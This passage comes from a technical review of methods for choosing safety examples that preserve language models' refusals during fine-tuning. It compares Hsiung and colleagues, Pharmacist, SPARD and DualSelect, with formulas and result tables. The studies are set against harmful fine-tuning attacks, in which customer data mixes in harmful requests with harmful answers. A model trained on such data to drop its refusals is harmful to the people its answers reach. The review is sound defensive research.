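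$$a(s) = \frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{z \in D_T}\cos\big(f(s), f(z)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model's hidden state at the last token of the answer, taken from a chat model with no safety training. They then built three safety sets of 1,000 examples each: those with the highest averages, those with the lowest, and a random draw. They did the same with 5,000 examples per set. Because there are only 7,774 examples in total, the top 5,000 and the bottom 5,000 share 2,226, which makes those two sets less distinct.

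Next they fine-tuned each aligned model on one of four datasets: Alpaca, a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries called SAMSum, the 100 list requests, or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The harmfulness score is the percentage of answers to harmful test prompts that a moderation model labels unsafe. These are the scores for the two large harmless datasets, with 5,000 safety examples in the original training:

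| Harmful answers after fine-tuning (%) | High similarity | Random | Low similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, SAMSum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Alpaca | 76.0 | 71.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SAMSum | 81.7 | 79.7 | 76.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Alpaca | 65.7 | 66.3 | 62.3 |
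| Gemma-2-9B, SAMSum | 64.7 | 63.7 | 58.3 |

The paper emphasises the gap between high and low similarity, which is up to 10.33 percentage points. The gap between low similarity and random selection matters more to someone choosing data, but it is usually smaller. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of a third, which suggests 300 test prompts. With that many prompts, the difference between two rates in this range has a standard error of about 4 points, so few of the individual gaps are clearly larger than noise.

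However, the low-similarity set did better than the random one in 30 of 32 comparisons across four models, two set sizes and four datasets, by about 4 points on average. This is decent evidence for a small effect, but weaker than 32 independent tests would provide, because each model had only one random set of each size, so one unlucky draw would affect four comparisons.

Some of the gap between high and low similarity existed before fine-tuning. The Llama-2-13B model aligned on high-similarity examples gave harmful answers to 16.7% of prompts at the start, compared with 10.3% for the low-similarity version. Both Gemma models show a similar difference. These models seem to have learned less about refusing from examples close to the task data, which is a separate problem from losing refusals sooner during fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, the low-similarity and random versions started within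 about a percentage point of each other, so comparing those two is a better test of how well refusals last.

Hsiung and colleagues also tested replay by mixing Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples into the task data. These examples equalled 3% of the task data's size and were not chosen by similarity. For the Llama-2-7B model aligned on 5,000 random examples, replay cut harmful answers from 41.3% to 23.0% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and from 36.7% to 3.3% after SAMSum. When the original safety training used low-similarity examples instead, the rates with the same replay were 17.3% and 2.0%. Replay reduced harmful answers much more than the choice of alignment data did.

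The rule is awkward to apply because a developer has to know the task before aligning the model. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a company offering fine-tuning could keep several models aligned on different data and give each customer the one whose safety data least resembles the customer's dataset.

### A retest with noisier safety data

In *Pharmacist*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025) compared the low-similarity rule with their own method, which uses bilevel optimisation to learn which alignment examples to keep. They too selected data for the original safety training. They aligned Llama2-7B on 5,000 of 11,604 BeaverTails examples, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, mostly GSM8K maths problems. Between 0% and 30% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. They repeated the experiment using 2,500 selected examples from the 5,018 in RepNoise-Refusal, a second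 safety dataset.

Their harmfulness score is the percentage of unsafe answers to 1,000 BeaverTails test prompts. The averages below cover five levels of harmful data, including zero.

| Harmful answers (%) | All examples | Random | Low similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, average | 62.1 | 65.1 | 76.7 |
| BeaverTails, clean task data | 57.5 | 59.7 | 76.0 |
| RepNoise-Refusal, average | 25.9 | 29.5 | 29.3 |
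| RepNoise-Refusal, clean task data | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

On BeaverTails, low-similarity selection was clearly worse than random selection. It was also worse on other models, by 13.5 points on both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B when a tenth of the task data was harmful. On RepNoise-Refusal, the two methods were about equal.

Liu and colleagues conclude that dissimilarity alone isn't enough on complex datasets. The quality of the answers probably explains much of the difference. A model aligned on all of BeaverTails and then fine-tuned on clean maths data gave harmful answers to 57.5% of prompts, compared with 2.3% when it was aligned on RepNoise-Refusal instead. Many BeaverTails examples evidently teach little about refusing, which fits *DataRx*'s earlier finding that adding more of them to fine-tuning data made models less safe. The low-similarity rule doesn't check quality, so it can fill the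 set with poor examples that look nothing like a maths problem. Hsiung and colleagues ran little risk of this because one well-aligned model had written every response in their pool.

The retest wasn't an exact replication. Selecting the examples took about 20 seconds and 0.73 GB of graphics memory, while a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 GB at the usual precision. Liu and colleagues must have computed similarity with a much smaller model than Hsiung and colleagues did, and the two models may rank examples differently. The result shows that the rule can backfire badly on an ordinary safety dataset, but it doesn't refute the original finding.

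### Similar examples during fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues study replay directly, in a setting where a customer uploads task data containing a harmful fine-tuning attack and the company adds safety examples before training. They built the attacked dataset from GSM8K training problems, supplemented with problems from a second maths dataset, and added harmful requests with harmful answers equal to 10% of the task data.

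They score the relevance of a safety example $x_i$ by its closest match anywhere in the fine-tuning data $D_{ft}$, including the harmful part:

$$q_i = \max_{z \in D_{ft}} \cos\big(\phi(x_i), \phi(z)\big).$$

The vector $\phi$ is the average of the model's final-layer hidden states over all the tokens in a text.

In a first experiment, they drew safety examples at different levels of similarity from BeaverTails and LatHarmful, a collection of about 5,000 harmful instructions with both harmful and harmless answers. GPT-4o mini graded the trained model's answers from 1 to 5, and any grade above 2 counted as a successful attack. Attack success fell from 68.8% for the least similar examples to 11.4% at moderate-to-high similarity, then rose to 16.6% when average similarity reached about 0.94.

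Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to redundancy. The examples closest to the fine-tuning data tend to be close to one another, so they protect against only a few harms. A rise of 5 points at one end of a curve is weak evidence for this, but the explanation leads to a method they test more thoroughly.

### Balancing relevance with diversity

The method uses a determinantal point process, or DPP, a probability distribution over sets that favours sets whose members differ. Take two examples whose vectors have length 1 and whose cosine similarity is $s$. Arrange all the similarities in a matrix and take its determinant:

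$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2 .$$

This is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span. It is 1 for vectors at right angles and 0 for identical ones. For a larger set $C$, the determinant of the similarity matrix $L_C$ is the squared volume that the vectors span, and it shrinks towards 0 if any example's vector is nearly a linear combination of the others.

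A DPP makes the probability of choosing a set proportional to this volume:

$$P(C) = \frac{\det(L_C)}{\det(I + L)} .$$

The denominator is the sum of the determinants of every subset, so the probabilities add up to 1. With two examples, the subsets are the empty set, each example alone, and the pair. Their determinants are 1, 1, 1 and $1 - s^2$, which add up to $4 - s^2$, the value of $\det(I+L)$.

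On its own, this rewards diversity regardless of relevance. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each similarity by the relevance of both examples, raised to a power $\beta$:

$$\hat{L}_{ij} = (q_i q_j)^\beta L_{ij} .$$

Every entry in row $i$ now contains the factor $q_i^\beta$, and so does every entry in column $i$. A factor shared by a whole row or column comes out of a determinant, so each example contributes $q_i^\beta$ twice:

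$$\det(\hat{L}_C) = \det(L_C)\prod_{i \in C} q_i^{2\beta} .$$

The product rewards relevance and the determinant rewards diversity. Setting $\beta = 0$ removes relevance altogether.

Chen and colleagues use $\beta = 4$, which raises relevance to the eighth power. They need a high power because the relevance scores are close together. When the attack data came from BeaverTails, for example, 69% of the safety examples scored above 0.9. An example with relevance 0.95 is only 6% more relevant than one with 0.90, but raising both scores to the eighth power widens the gap to 54%.

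Suppose the replay set has room for two examples. Two near-duplicates with relevance 0.95 and 0.94 and a similarity of 0.98 get a score of

$$(0.95 \times 0.94)^8 \times (1 - 0.98^2) \approx 0.404 \times 0.040 \approx 0.016 .$$

Replacing the second with an example of relevance 0.90 and a similarity of 0.3 to the first gives

$$(0.95 \times 0.90)^8 \times (1 - 0.3^2) \approx 0.286 \times 0.91 \approx 0.26 .$$

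The more varied pair scores 16 times higher, despite being less relevant. Even if the replacement had a similarity of 0.9 to the first example, the pair would score 0.054, over three times as much as the near-duplicates. In the original comparison, $\beta$ would have to exceed about 36 for the near-duplicates to score higher. In Chen and colleagues' tests, $\beta$ values from 4 to 10 gave the lowest attack success. Smaller values gave too little weight to relevance, and much larger ones removed the diversity.

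Finding the set with the largest determinant would mean comparing an enormous number of sets, so the method builds one greedily. If the current set is $C$, adding candidate $i$ multiplies the determinant by

$$\Delta_i = \hat{L}_{ii} - v_i^\top \hat{L}_C^{-1} v_i ,$$

where $v_i$ lists the candidate's weighted similarities to the examples already in the set. The first term equals $q_i^{2\beta}$, the candidate's own relevance. The second term subtracts whatever the set already covers. At each step, the method adds the candidate with the largest $\Delta_i$.

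In the example, the method first picks the candidate with relevance 0.95, since $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$ is the largest value. For the second pick, the formula reduces to $q_i^8(1 - s^2)$, which is 0.024 for the near-duplicate and 0.39 for the more distant candidate, so the method picks the distant one. Multiplying each figure by 0.66 gives the two pair scores.

The greedy method doesn't guarantee the best possible set, but it is fast. Its running time is proportional to the size of the pool and to the square of the replay budget. On a single GPU, computing the vectors took 3.4 minutes and selecting the examples took 0.12 seconds, out of a training run of more than four hours.

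### The projection step

Chen and colleagues also change how the model trains on the replay set. Ordinary mixing adds the safety loss to the task loss and lets the two compete. Their method minimises the task loss while trying to keep the safety loss below a threshold $\tau$. It repeats three steps:

1. Take an ordinary training step on a batch of task data.
2. Measure the loss $\ell$ on one example from the replay set.
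3. If $\ell$ is at or below $\tau$, continue. If it is higher, move the parameters against that example's gradient $g$ by a multiple $\alpha$, where

$$\alpha = \min\left(\frac{\ell - \tau}{\lVert g\rVert^2},\ \eta_{safe}\right).$$

A move of $-\alpha g$ lowers the loss by about $\alpha\lVert g\rVert^2$, so the fraction gives the smallest move that brings the loss back to the threshold. This projects the parameters onto the nearest point of the region that counts as safe. The cap $\eta_{safe}$ prevents very large corrections, for which the first-order estimate would be unreliable.

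Chen and colleagues use a threshold of 0.2 and set the cap equal to the task learning rate, 0.00005. With these settings, the cap applies to a safety example with a loss of 0.5 unless $\lVert g\rVert^2$ is greater than 6,000. When the cap applies, the correction is a normal training step on one safety example at the full learning rate. The cap matters in practice, because removing it lowered average attack success from 9.5% to 5.0% but also cut maths accuracy from 85.8% to 81.9%.

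This could make such a difference because, in the first-order formula for replay, a replayed example $s$ protects an unseen harmful prompt $h$ only through the term $\lambda\, g_h \cdot g_s$. When safety examples make up about 3% of a mixed dataset, the average weight $\lambda$ is about 0.03. With the projection step, $\lambda$ can be as high as 1 whenever the safety loss is above the threshold. These numbers are only a guide because the real optimiser rescales its steps, but the projection step gives the same replay set much more weight in training.

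The choice of examples affects only the product $g_h \cdot g_s$. If $\lambda$ is tiny, choosing better examples makes little difference.

### What selection adds with and without projection

For their main experiments, Chen and colleagues built a safety pool from four datasets: BeaverTails, LatHarmful, BeaverTails rephrased as instructions, and LatHarmful rephrased as questions. Each pool entry pairs a harmful request with a safe response. The replay budget was 3% of the fine-tuning data. They attacked the model with harmful answers from each of the four datasets in turn and averaged the results.

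The starting model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, had an attack success rate of 19.0%. Fine-tuning it on the attacked maths data with no safety examples raised the rate to 87.9%. The next table shows the results for different replay sets.

| Average attack success (%) | Ordinary mixing | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.6 | 15.9 |
| Lowest similarity | 82.1 | 58.8 |
| Highest similarity | 74.6 | 16.5 |
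| Relevance and diversity | 74.9 | 9.5 |

With ordinary mixing, careful selection did no better than random selection. The comparison is imperfect because the paper doesn't name the pool behind the 73.6% baseline, which follows Bianchi and colleagues' method. The selected sets and the random set with projection all come from the four-dataset pool. If the baseline used Bianchi and colleagues' own examples, the results in the first column reflect different pools as well as different ways of choosing. The paper doesn't test a random draw from the four-dataset pool with ordinary mixing, which would isolate the effect of selection. Still, the selected sets only equaled the baseline, despite the advantage of coming from a pool matched to the attacks.

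Projection reduced attack success far more than selection did. Using projection with random examples lowered attack success to 15.9%, and choosing examples for relevance and diversity lowered it by another 6.4 points. Selection helped against all four attacks, by 4.3 to 10.1 points, and the maths score was slightly higher (85.8% compared with 85.1%). Results from four separately trained models are more convincing than a single run, but all four started from the same model and learned the same task.

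The ablation doesn't show whether the benefit comes from the safety threshold itself or only from the extra training on safety examples. Repeating the same 3% of examples about 30 times in an ordinary mixture would give them a similar weight, but Chen and colleagues don't report that test. If repetition worked equally well, a developer could get most of the benefit without a new training algorithm.

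Choosing examples by relevance alone worked no better than choosing them at random, even with projection. This is less surprising given how many safety examples score above 0.9. A random sample is therefore already mostly relevant, and it is more varied than the top-ranked examples. The low-similarity set comes from the unusual examples at the bottom of the ranking. When these were replayed with projection, attack success was 34.8% when the attack came from BeaverTails and 79.8% when it came from the LatHarmful questions.

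Two other experiments compared random mixing with a method that combines projection with selecting examples for relevance and diversity. On LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, average attack success was 12.1% with the combined method and 82.0% with random mixing. For Qwen fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the figures were 14.5% and 41.7%. The paper attributes part of these gains to selection, but neither experiment separates the effect of selection from that of projection.

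Chen and colleagues measured task accuracy but not over-refusal. Their fine-tuned Qwen model was safer than the original, with an attack success rate of 9.5% against 19.0%, but it may also refuse more harmless requests because it was trained heavily on a pool in which every request is harmful.

### Similar to the task or to the attack?

The two research groups calculate similarity differently, and the difference matters most when the task data contains an attack. Imagine a refusal about poisons and a dataset of 900 maths problems and 100 harmful requests. Suppose its similarity is 0.2 to every maths problem and 0.5 on average to the harmful requests, with 0.9 for the closest. Hsiung and colleagues' average would be

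$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.23,$$

and most of it would come from the maths. Chen and colleagues' maximum would be 0.9 and would depend on one harmful request. A refusal almost always resembles some harmful request more than it resembles a sum about apples, so with attacked data the maximum mostly measures closeness to the attack.

Chen and colleagues' plot of the selected examples supports this reading. The examples with the highest relevance cluster tightly around the attack data, not the maths problems. The advantage of "task-relevant" examples in this experiment is therefore better described as an advantage of refusals that resemble the attack data.

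Such refusals are easy to find in the pool because the attack and safety examples come from the same four datasets, and LatHarmful gives every instruction both a harmful and a harmless answer. The best match for an attack example may be the same request with a harmless answer, and the paper describes no step to remove such pairs. The test prompts also come from held-out parts of these datasets. If an attacker used a kind of harmful request unlike those in the pool, the defender would have worse matches.

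If similarity scores can find refusals that match the attack, they can also find the attack examples. A company could check the customer examples most similar to its refusals and remove the harmful ones before training. Selecting refusals by similarity would then help mainly against attacks that this filter missed.

None of the selection tests used clean data, so they don't show whether similarity helps when the new task is harmless. Chen and colleagues note that when the fine-tuning data lies far from all the available safety data, the relevance scores become nearly uniform and the method selects for diversity alone. A clean maths dataset could well be such a case, so diversity may matter more than relevance for the common problem of a model forgetting its refusals while it learns something harmless.

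Tracking the attack also doesn't resolve the disagreement with Hsiung and colleagues. One of their four datasets consisted entirely of harmful requests with harmful answers, so examples similar to the task were also similar to the attack. Low-similarity safety examples still did better than random ones in six of eight comparisons on this dataset, with one tie and one loss. Gemma-2-2B aligned on 5,000 examples gave harmful answers 75.0% of the time with the low-similarity set and 82.3% with the random set. Examples unlike the attack did slightly better than random in original safety training but much worse in replay with projection.

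### How much timing explains

That contrast is the best evidence that timing matters, and the first-order formula gives a reason to expect it. Safety examples used only in the original training have no gradient in the later steps, so $\lambda$ is zero. They affect the outcome only through the parameters from which fine-tuning starts, so a good set is one whose effects the task gradient $g_T$ is least likely to undo. A replayed example acts through $g_h \cdot g_s$ at every step that includes it, and it helps most if it teaches the model to refuse the same requests that the attack teaches it to answer. A refusal similar to the attack data could therefore be valuable when replayed, even if fine-tuning would easily undo its effect when it is used only in the original training.

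But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also selected examples for the original safety training, and their low-similarity set did worse than a random one. Attack data can't explain that result either, since the low-similarity set did 16 points worse even when the maths data was clean. The quality of the safety pool is the more likely cause. It may also partly explain why dissimilar examples did poorly in replay, because Chen and colleagues took part of their pool from BeaverTails too.

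To separate these causes, an experiment would need to rank one pool of clean refusals by a single similarity measure, then use the same high-similarity, low-similarity and random sets for both original safety training and replay. Until someone runs that experiment, the effect sizes are the best guide for replay. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, dissimilar alignment data improved on random data by about 4 points, whereas replaying dissimilar examples with projection raised attack success by 43 points over a random draw. A developer choosing a replay set therefore has little reason to look for examples unlike the task, but a random draw already avoids most of the danger of replaying such examples.

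## Choosing examples whose gradients conflict with the task

Researchers in continual learning were choosing replay examples by their gradients well before anyone tried it on refusals. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (Aljundi, Lin and colleagues, 2019) filled a small memory with old examples whose gradients pointed in directions as different as possible. A few months later, *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval* (Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues, 2019) replayed the stored examples whose loss would increase most after the next training step. *What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) applied the second idea to language models and trained a predictor of which old examples an update would make the model get wrong.

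The 2019 memory method starts from the condition that no step should raise the loss on any old example, which to first order means $g_T \cdot g_i \ge 0$ for every old example $i$. A small memory can enforce only some of these conditions, so the method keeps examples with widely differing gradients, which rule out the most harmful steps. With room for 300 examples, it reached 82.6% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 37.5% for a random memory. But the random memory was badly skewed towards recent data. In a similar test on photographs, it ended with 849 examples from the last task and 24 from the first three combined. Reservoir sampling, which keeps a uniform sample of everything seen so far, reached 69.1% against the method's 78.0% on data where one task had ten times as many examples as each of the others. Random mixing from a fixed safety pool isn't skewed towards recent data,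 so a gain as large as the one over the random memory would be surprising there.

Maximally interfered retrieval takes a trial step on the new data, giving parameters $\theta^v$, and scores each stored example by how much its loss rises:

$$\ell_{\theta^v}(x) - \ell_\theta(x) \approx -\eta\, g_x \cdot g_T .$$

The right-hand side estimates to first order how much a task step damages a safety example, so this method scores 50 random candidates at a time and replays the ten whose gradients conflict most with the task gradient. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 47.6% with 100 stored photographs per class, but only from 27.5% to 29.8% with 20 per class.

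### Can gradients predict forgetting?

Jin and Ren showed that predicting which examples a model will forget can make replay much more effective. They corrected a series of errors in FLAN-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, and measured the share of previously correct answers it lost. That share was 5.5% without replay, 3.3% with random replay, 2.7% with maximally interfered retrieval and 0.3% with their own predictor, close to the 0.2% they got by replaying the examples the model had actually forgotten. Their predictor learns vectors for pairs of examples from records of past forgetting and doesn't use gradients.

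Gradients predicted forgetting poorly in their follow-up. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned models on dozens of tasks and measured how much each task raised the loss on thousands of earlier training texts. For a model with a billion parameters, the correlation between this increase and the inner product of the task and example gradients was 0.06. This may be because the inner product estimates the effect of one small training step, while fine-tuning takes many.

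They also found that replaying examples in proportion to the gradient inner product did no better than random replay. This is weaker evidence about conflict than it seems, because a large inner product means that the example agrees with the task. A variant of maximally interfered retrieval didn't beat random replay either. They did beat random replay by measuring the damage on 30 examples and estimating the rest from earlier tasks with a similar pattern of damage.

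The same data cast doubt on whether a replay set needs to be tailored to the task. In the OLMo models, a single pattern of which examples were fragile, scaled up or down for each task, accounted for more than half of the variation in forgetting. If refusals behave the same way, replaying a fixed list of the most fragile ones would give much of the benefit of a task-specific selection. But refusals may behave differently, because the texts in this experiment were mostly web documents that the models had not been trained to refuse.

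### The DualSelect objective

*Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *SPARD*, applies gradient conflict to safety with a method called DualSelect. The method chooses safety examples, which the paper calls references, and also filters the task data. The safety pool consists of prompts with safe responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations for training a helpful and harmless assistant.

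Let $w_i$ be 1 if task example $i$ is selected and 0 otherwise, and let $p_j$ do the same for reference $j$. Write $g_T(w)$ and $g_R(p)$ for the average gradients of the selected task examples and references. The objective is

$$\min_w \max_p\ \sum_i w_i L_i + \nu\sum_j p_j L_j - \mu \cos\big(g_T(w),\, g_R(p)\big),$$

with a fixed budget on each side. The constants $\nu$ and $\mu$ set the importance of the reference losses and of the conflict.

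Given the task data, the inner maximisation selects the worst-case references, which are those that the model currently fits worst and that the task gradient most opposes. The outer minimisation then picks task examples that are easy to learn and that keep this worst case mild. This approach is cautious because it assumes that future harmful prompts will resemble the refusal examples most at risk.

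Each choice depends on the other, and there are far too many combinations to check, so DualSelect holds one side fixed while it scores the other. With the task gradient fixed, the score of reference $j$ is

$$a_j = L_j - \frac{\mu}{\nu}\cos(g_j, g_T).$$

Chen, Zhang and colleagues derive this score from a smoothed version of the problem, in which each reference gets a weight proportional to $\exp(a_j/\gamma)$. As $\gamma$ shrinks, the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The algorithm skips the smoothing and takes the highest-scoring references.

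Suppose $\mu = \nu$ and the pool has three refusals:

| Refusal | Loss | Cosine with task gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.3 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

If there is room for only one example, the method chooses A, even though the model already has the lowest loss on it. A's gradient points almost directly opposite the task's, so training on the task will raise that loss. B has the highest loss, but training on the task will lower it anyway. The choice depends on the weights $\mu$ and $\nu$. If $\mu$ were half of $\nu$, all three examples would score 0.9, and if the ratio of $\mu$ to $\nu$ were any smaller, the method would choose B.

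The cosine also ignores the length of a refusal's gradient, although the first-order damage to the refusal grows with that length. Two refusals with the same cosine get the same conflict score even if one has a gradient ten times as long and therefore ten times the first-order damage. The loss term may partly compensate, because examples that a model fits badly tend to have longer gradients.

### One epoch of training

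An epoch is one pass through the task data. DualSelect trains as follows:

1. Train briefly on the task data alone and record the average task gradient.
2. Score every reference against that gradient, keep the top tenth of the pool and compute the average gradient $g_R$ of the examples kept.
3. In each batch, score task example $i$ by $L_i - \mu\cos(g_i, g_R)$. Keep the lowest-scoring examples until they contain 90% of the batch's answer tokens.
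4. Update the parameters with both gradients: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(g_T + \rho\, g_R)$.
5. After the epoch, replace the recorded task gradient with the average from the selected batches, and go back to step 2.

Unlike ordinary replay, which mixes safety examples into the training batches, this method adds the same vector $\rho\, g_R$ at every step until the next refresh. This takes little compute, but the vector gradually goes out of date as the model changes. The constant $\rho$ has the same role as the replay weight $\lambda$ in the first-order formula, and its default of 0.2 is several times the weight that a safety example gets when replay makes up 3% of the data.

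To first order, the combined step lowers the average loss on the selected references whenever

$$\rho > -\cos(g_T, g_R)\,\frac{\lVert g_T\rVert}{\lVert g_R\rVert}.$$

With a cosine of −0.1 and a task gradient twice as long as the reference gradient, $\rho$ has to exceed 0.2. A stronger conflict requires a larger $\rho$. But a reference that conflicts with the task has, by definition, a gradient that raises the task loss, so too much correction can hurt performance. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' tests, safety peaked at $\rho = 0.2$, and at 0.8 both safety and performance on ordinary instructions were lower.

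Several related methods use conflict to change the training step rather than to choose safety examples. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) corrects the task gradient as A-GEM does, then adds the safety gradient to the step. *NeuronGuard* (2026), which reports conflict in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps, corrects one of the two gradients, chosen at random, so that the correction doesn't always favor the same objective. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) needs no safety data and drops task examples with unusually large gradients. A developer could combine any of these methods with a better-chosen replay set.

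### Do different tasks need different refusals?

Before testing the full method, Chen, Zhang and colleagues checked whether different batches of task data select different references. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct briefly on the task, scored the safety pool separately for each batch, and compared the top-scoring sets. They measured overlap as the number of references in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.19 between batches, compared with 0.010 for random sets.

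An overlap of 0.19 means that two batches share about a third of their references. The overlap expected by chance implies that each set held about 2% of the pool, compared with the 10% used in training. Random sets that each held 10% would overlap by about 0.05.

About two thirds of the selected examples change from batch to batch, but the third that stays the same is far more than chance would produce. Some overlap is inevitable because the loss half of the score is the same for every batch. Some of the change is probably noise, since the gradient of a single batch is a rough estimate of what the task requires. Comparing two batches of the same kind of task would show how much of the change is noise, but the paper compares the overlap only with chance.

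When batches were sorted into reasoning, coding, writing, question answering and maths, the harm categories of the selected references varied between groups. This is better evidence that the changes are meaningful, but the paper shows the variation as a heat map and doesn't test whether it exceeds chance.

The researchers then trained for 50 more steps with each kind of reference set and tested the models on 1,024 other safety prompts. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each model's output probabilities had drifted from the original model's. Compared with training on the task alone, references chosen for the current batch reduced the median drift by 0.046 nats, and a fixed set reduced it by 0.025 nats. The benefit therefore extends to prompts outside the replay set, but less drift doesn't necessarily mean safer answers, because a model can also drift by refusing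 more firmly.

The full method, though, normally refreshes its references only once per epoch, so very different batches share the same set. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues refreshed them more often, training took 36% longer and the safety score was 87.9, compared with 88.0 for the once-per-epoch schedule. More frequent refreshing should have helped if each batch needed its own refusals, so the useful information seems to lie in the overall direction of the task and in how the model changes from epoch to epoch.

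### Random, high-loss and conflicting references

In the most informative experiment, Chen, Zhang and colleagues kept the task examples fixed and changed only the references. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on REDORCA, which mixes 90,000 ordinary instruction examples with 22,000 potentially unsafe conversations from Anthropic's attempts to provoke a chatbot, so up to a fifth of the data may teach harmful behaviour.

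Their safety score is a win rate against a model with standard fine-tuning. The judge, GPT-5.3 Chat, picks the answer that is safer while still appropriately helpful. A tie counts as half a win, so a score of 50 means no improvement. The prompts come from the HH test set, which belongs to the same family as the safety pool, and from HEx-PHI, the set of harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used.

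| Win rate against standard fine-tuning (%) | HH | HEx-PHI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fixed | 81.5 | 80.1 | 80.8 |
| Random, refreshed | 82.9 | 80.6 | 81.7 |
| High loss, fixed | 84.2 | 81.7 | 82.9 |
| High loss and conflict, fixed | 86.2 | 82.8 | 84.5 |
| High loss and agreement with the task, refreshed | 85.3 | 82.5 | 83.9 |
| High loss and conflict, refreshed (DualSelect) | 91.1 | 84.9 | 88.0 |

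Choosing references with a high loss gains 2.1 points over a fixed random set. Also considering average conflict adds 1.5 points, and updating the choice during training adds another 3.5. Performance on ordinary instructions stays within a point throughout.

The best evidence for choosing conflicting gradients is the comparison between the last two rows. Both methods favour high-loss references and refresh them, but one prefers gradients that agree with the task and the other prefers gradients that oppose it. The method that prefers opposing gradients scores 4.1 points higher. The paper reports only averages over three runs for this experiment, with no error estimates. In its main results, however, the average safety scores vary by about 0.2 points between runs, so the gap is probably real for this model and dataset.

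Some evidence from outside safety supports replaying high-loss examples. *SuRe* (2025) prioritized old examples on which a language model had high loss, and compared this with replaying a uniform sample. Average accuracy rose from 76.9% to 77.2% on a standard sequence of tasks, a tiny gain, and from 69.1% to 72.1% on longer sequences.

In the table, DualSelect's gain over fixed random references is also larger on HH (9.6 points) than on HEx-PHI (4.7 points). The method does best on prompts from the same source as its safety pool, so the HEx-PHI gain is a better guide to what a developer could expect on unfamiliar requests.

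### How much credit the references deserve

Fixed random references achieve 30.8 of the 38.0 points by which the full method exceeds 50, or about four fifths of the gain. But every model in the table also trained on task data that DualSelect had filtered, so this result doesn't show that random replay is nearly as good as careful selection. Other tests show how much the filter contributes.

| Version of DualSelect | Average win rate (%) |
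|---|---|
| Full method | 88.0 |
| Filtered task data, no reference gradient in the update | 82.4 |
| Conflicting references, no scoring of task examples | 81.4 |

Filtering the task data without adding any reference gradient gave a win rate of 82.4%, slightly better than similar filtering plus random references. Random safety examples therefore added no measurable benefit here. The filter probably works well because the data contain many unsafe conversations, whose gradients are likely to oppose those of refusals. Removing the most opposed tenth of the answer text should remove some of the worst of them.

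Oddly, random references do slightly worse than none, and the paper doesn't discuss this. The HH-RLHF responses may be of mixed quality, so that their average gradient pulls the model towards another assistant's style as well as towards safety. If so, selecting by loss and conflict might help partly by finding the responses with a clear refusal. Inspecting the selected examples would test this.

The third row of the table is stronger evidence for choosing references by conflict. Conflicting references still gave a win rate of 81.4% without any scoring of the task examples. A model trained on unfiltered task data with safety examples mixed in, following Bianchi and colleagues, reached only 56.6%. But its safety examples made up just 2% to 3% of the training tokens, so they had much less weight than a reference gradient added to every step. In the *SPARD* experiments, giving random examples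 more weight accounted for most of the improvement, and the difference in weight could explain most of the gap here too.

Random references have not been tested at the same strength with unfiltered task data. If they also gave a win rate near 80%, the choice of references would matter little, but if the rate stayed in the fifties, gradient conflict would be a very good guide to choosing them. For now, the controlled comparison supports an advantage of about 7 points for conflicting references over random ones when the task data are already filtered.

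### Why a tenth of the pool beat the whole pool

Chen, Zhang and colleagues got the best results with a tenth of the safety pool. Smaller sets missed some of the conflicts. The whole pool gave worse scores, which the paper reports only in a chart. The extra safety data lowered the scores because DualSelect averages the reference gradients.

Take a direction in parameter space that refusals about fraud depend on. Suppose that one safety example in ten has a gradient component of 1 along it, the others have 0, and the task gradient has −0.15. Averaging over the whole pool gives 0.1, which $\rho = 0.2$ reduces to 0.02. The combined gradient is then

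$$-0.15 + 0.02 = -0.13,$$

so the step still raises the loss on the fraud refusals. Averaging over only the relevant tenth gives a component of 1, and the combined gradient becomes

$$-0.15 + 0.2 = 0.05,$$

which lowers it. A tenfold increase in $\rho$ would have the same effect along this direction while using the whole pool, but it would also multiply every other component of the safety gradient by ten and disrupt the task.

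This also explains why random references do poorly. The average gradient of a random tenth of the pool is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average over the whole pool. In both averages, the few refusals that training on the task could weaken have little weight.

In ordinary mixing, by contrast, each safety example adds its own loss to the total, so including nine irrelevant refusals doesn't shrink the contribution of the relevant one. The result is therefore no evidence that a developer who mixes safety examples into the data should discard nine tenths of them.

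### Cost and over-refusal

DualSelect used 1.34 times the computing time of standard fine-tuning: 0.44 for scoring and 0.90 for training on the reduced data. Memory use barely changed. A version with fixed random references took 1.11 times as long as standard fine-tuning, and SEAL, a bilevel method, took 2.05 times as long.

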